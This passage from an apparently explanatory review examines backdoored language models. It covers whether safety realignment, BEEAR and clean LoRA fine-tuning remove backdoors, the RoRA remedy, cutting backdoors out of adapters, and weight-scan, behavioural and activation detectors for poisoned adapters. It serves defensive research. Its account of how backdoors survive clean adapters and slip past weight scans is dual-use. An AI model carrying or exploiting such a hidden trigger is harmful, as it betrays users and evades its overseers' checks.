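| Llama 3B, assistant | 82 → 88 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen 4B, base | 64 → 72 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen 4B, assistant | 56 → 6 | 0 → 0 |

With 50 test requests, the rise from 84% to 86% in the smallest model amounts to one request and the rise from 64% to 72% to four, too few to show that realignment strengthened the backdoor. The fall from 56% to 6% is much too large to be chance.

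The base version of the same Qwen model kept its backdoor, so size can't explain that fall. Prior safety training alone can't explain it either, because the Llama assistant also had that training and kept its backdoor. Li and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the combination of model family and prior safety training.

Oddly, the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model complied with every request after it was trained on refusals. The researchers counted any answer without typical refusal words as compliance, so incoherent answers would have counted too. Some of the apparent loss of safety could therefore be a decline in answer quality.

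Li and colleagues also tried BEEAR, a method that searches for changes to a model's internal representations that bring out harmful behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely despite them. On one set of harmful requests, BEEAR cut the ASR of this backdoor from 52% to 0% in the Qwen base model and from 88% to 55% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model. It had almost no effect on the 1-billion-parameter model. The Llama assistant's ASR rose from 2% to 4% on the same requests and by 20 points on another set, so the results don't consistently show better removal in larger models. Li and colleagues suggest that BEEAR works poorly on models that don't already refuse reliably.

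### Why a clean adapter can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning with LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, along with any backdoor in them. In tests by Li and colleagues on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, two backdoors still had an attack success rate of at least 99.7% after training on clean data with LoRA or another kind of adapter. The same problem can arise if someone merges a poisoned adapter into a model and a developer later trains a new adapter on top.

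Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that low rank is not the main reason LoRA fails to remove backdoors. A new adapter could cancel the part of the frozen weights that carries the backdoor, but clean data gives little indication of which part that is. The adapter could also favour the correct answer strongly enough to outweigh the trigger. Luong and Chen calculate how strong the adapter would have to be to do this.

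#### The scaling threshold

The analysis covers a single layer that chooses between labels. LoRA multiplies the adapter's product $BA$ by $s = \alpha/r$. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest length it can give an input of length 1. This value is $\sigma_W$ for the frozen weights and $\sigma_\Delta$ for $BA$.

On an input with the trigger, the frozen weights favour the attacker's label by an amount proportional to $\rho_{\text{bd}}\sigma_W$. The adapter favours the correct label by at least $s(\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}})\sigma_\Delta$ on the same scale. Here $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ measures the strength of the backdoor, $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ the adapter's support for the correct label on clean inputs, and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ how much the trigger can weaken that support. All three lie between 0 and 1. The correct label wins if the multiplier exceeds

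$$s^*=\frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

Suppose the frozen weights can stretch an input 20 times as much as the adapter can, with $\rho_{\text{bd}}=0.5$, $\rho_{\text{cl}}=0.6$ and $\rho_{\text{tr}}=0.1$. The threshold is then 20. An adapter with $\alpha=16$ and rank 16 has a multiplier of 1, which is far too low to guarantee that the adapter overrides the backdoor.

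The result assumes that the layer is linear, that all inputs have length 1, and that the adapter's support for the correct label is greater than the trigger's effect on it. Real models have many layers and are not linear. The stated assumptions also contain an error. They require the backdoor to be at least as strong as $\rho_{\text{bd}}$, but the guarantee holds only if it is no stronger. Setting $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ to the backdoor's exact strength, or to 1, fixes this. Exceeding the threshold is sufficient but not necessary, so an adapter below it might still remove a backdoor.

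Experiments support the general idea. In BERT and RoBERTa models, the adapter's largest singular value was far below that of the frozen weights in every layer. When Luong and Chen multiplied a trained LLaMA adapter by larger and larger factors, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply. Very large factors, such as 128, also reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

#### The proposed remedy

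Their remedy, RoRA, changes LoRA in three ways:

- During training, it randomly drops part of the frozen weights' contribution, so the adapter has to learn more of the task itself.
- It penalises overlap between the adapter and the main directions of the frozen weights, which may include the backdoor.
- After training, it scales up the adapter in each layer until its largest singular value matches that of the frozen weights.

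The table gives the percentage ASR of a rare-word trigger after each model was fine-tuned on clean film reviews.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 77.6 | 99.7 | 7.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 13.8 | 99.7 | 6.5 |
| LLaMA | 33.7 | 100.0 | 2.3 |

Accuracy on clean reviews was at most 2.2 points lower with RoRA than with LoRA. Since RoRA also trains a low-rank adapter, low rank alone can't explain why LoRA fails to remove these backdoors.

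RoRA worked less well when the trigger was a whole sentence and the task was to judge whether a text was grammatical. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 60% for BERT and 75% for RoBERTa. Full fine-tuning did worse on the grammar task, leaving ASR above 98% for every model and trigger, so training all the weights doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either.

Luong and Chen did not compare models of different sizes within a family. In their formula, size could matter through the ratio $\sigma_W/\sigma_\Delta$. If larger models need relatively smaller updates to learn a task, the ratio would rise and LoRA would be less likely to override a backdoor. An easy way to check would be to measure the ratio in several sizes of one model family.

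### Cutting a backdoor out of an adapter

If the backdoor is in the adapter, a defender may be able to remove it by switching off the parts responsible. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports doing this with a sparse version of LoRA on Gemma 2 2B and on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Switching off the identified parts removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of test prompts in every case.

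The side effects of removing the backdoor varied with model size when the adapter covered only one layer. The 7-billion-parameter model kept its fine-tuned ability to follow instructions, while the two smaller models usually lost most of what the adapter had taught them. The parts carrying the backdoor were much smaller in the larger model, which may explain the difference. When adapters covered several layers, removal did little damage at any size. These results suggest that backdoors in larger models can be easier to remove cleanly, although the results come from only one model above 2 billion parameters and a special kind of adapter.

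### Scanning an adapter's weights

Lelle tested whether a defender could recognise a poisoned adapter from its weights, without running the model. The method multiplies $B$ by $A$ for each of the 196 matrices the adapter modifies and calculates the typical size of the entries in each product. The score is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes, which is high when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

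Lelle judged the scores by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means every poisoned adapter scores above every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The table compares the Qwen 2.5 models, with scores in millionths.

| | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
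|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoned adapters | 30 | 19 |
| Range of clean scores | 102.4–105.2 | 57.8–63.2 |
| Range of poisoned scores | 106.2–111.9 | 57.3–64.2 |
| Average rise due to poison | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation of clean scores | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AUC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

When each poisoned adapter was compared with each clean one, the poisoned adapter had the higher score in all 120 pairs for the smaller model but in only 49 of 76 for the larger one. In the larger model, the poison raised the score much less, and the scores of clean adapters varied more.

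Most of that variation came from the random seed. In the larger model, adapters trained with one seed scored between 57.3 and 60.0 regardless of the amount of poison, while those trained with another scored between 61.4 and 63.8. A clean adapter with the second seed could therefore look more suspicious than a heavily poisoned one with the first. None of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 on the larger model.

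The smaller model's poisoned adapters were trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples, while most of the larger model's were trained on 3 to 15, which might have made them harder to detect. But the larger model's scores overlapped with those of clean adapters even at 15 poisoned examples, when the backdoor worked 96% of the time. The lower number of poisoned examples is therefore unlikely to fully explain the overlap.

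The cause could be something other than size. The same statistic also failed on Llama 3.2 1B, with an AUC of 0.556, although four other statistics perfectly separated that model's three poisoned adapters from its three clean ones. Those perfect separations are weak evidence, because a useless statistic would rank all three poisoned adapters highest one time in 20, and Lelle tried many statistics. Two Qwen sizes are too few to show whether weight scans generally get worse as models grow.

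Even the perfect result at 1.5 billion parameters provides little evidence about false alarms, because Lelle set the threshold at the highest of four clean scores. A fifth clean adapter from the same distribution would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above all four and being wrongly flagged. The threshold also depends on rank. The one for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

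### Testing what an adapter does

Lelle's other method runs the model on malicious prompts with various phrases placed in front, and records how often each phrase makes the classifier label the prompts benign. The score is the highest of these rates minus the average, so it rises when one phrase is unusually effective. Lelle set a threshold of 0.025 using adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and applied it unchanged to the larger one.

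The detector correctly classified all seven of the larger model's adapters tested. The clean adapter scored 0.016, and the six poisoned ones scored between 0.382 and 0.847. With 15 poisoned examples, the score was 0.222 for the smaller model and 0.824 for the larger. The larger model's backdoor was easier to detect at that poison count because it worked more often. With 25 examples, when both backdoors had saturated, the scores were almost equal, at 0.718 and 0.739.

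This is a small test, with one clean adapter and a single seed for the larger model. Several of the defender's phrases also resembled the trigger, although none was the trigger itself. When Lelle removed all of these for the smaller model, the method still caught 25 of 30 poisoned adapters, and the five it missed had weaker backdoors. With a different trigger and no similar phrases, the score failed to distinguish poisoned adapters (0.019 to 0.031) from a clean one (0.029). Lelle did not report this harder test for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the method's success at both sizes has been shown only when the defender's phrases are close to the trigger.

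Defenders can also look for triggers while a model is in use. Cui and colleagues tried a detector that monitors activations in their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It flagged 99% of inputs with the trigger, but also 10% of clean ones. If one input in 1,000 contained the trigger, about 99% of the detector's alarms would be false. Cui and colleagues did not test the detector on their other two models.
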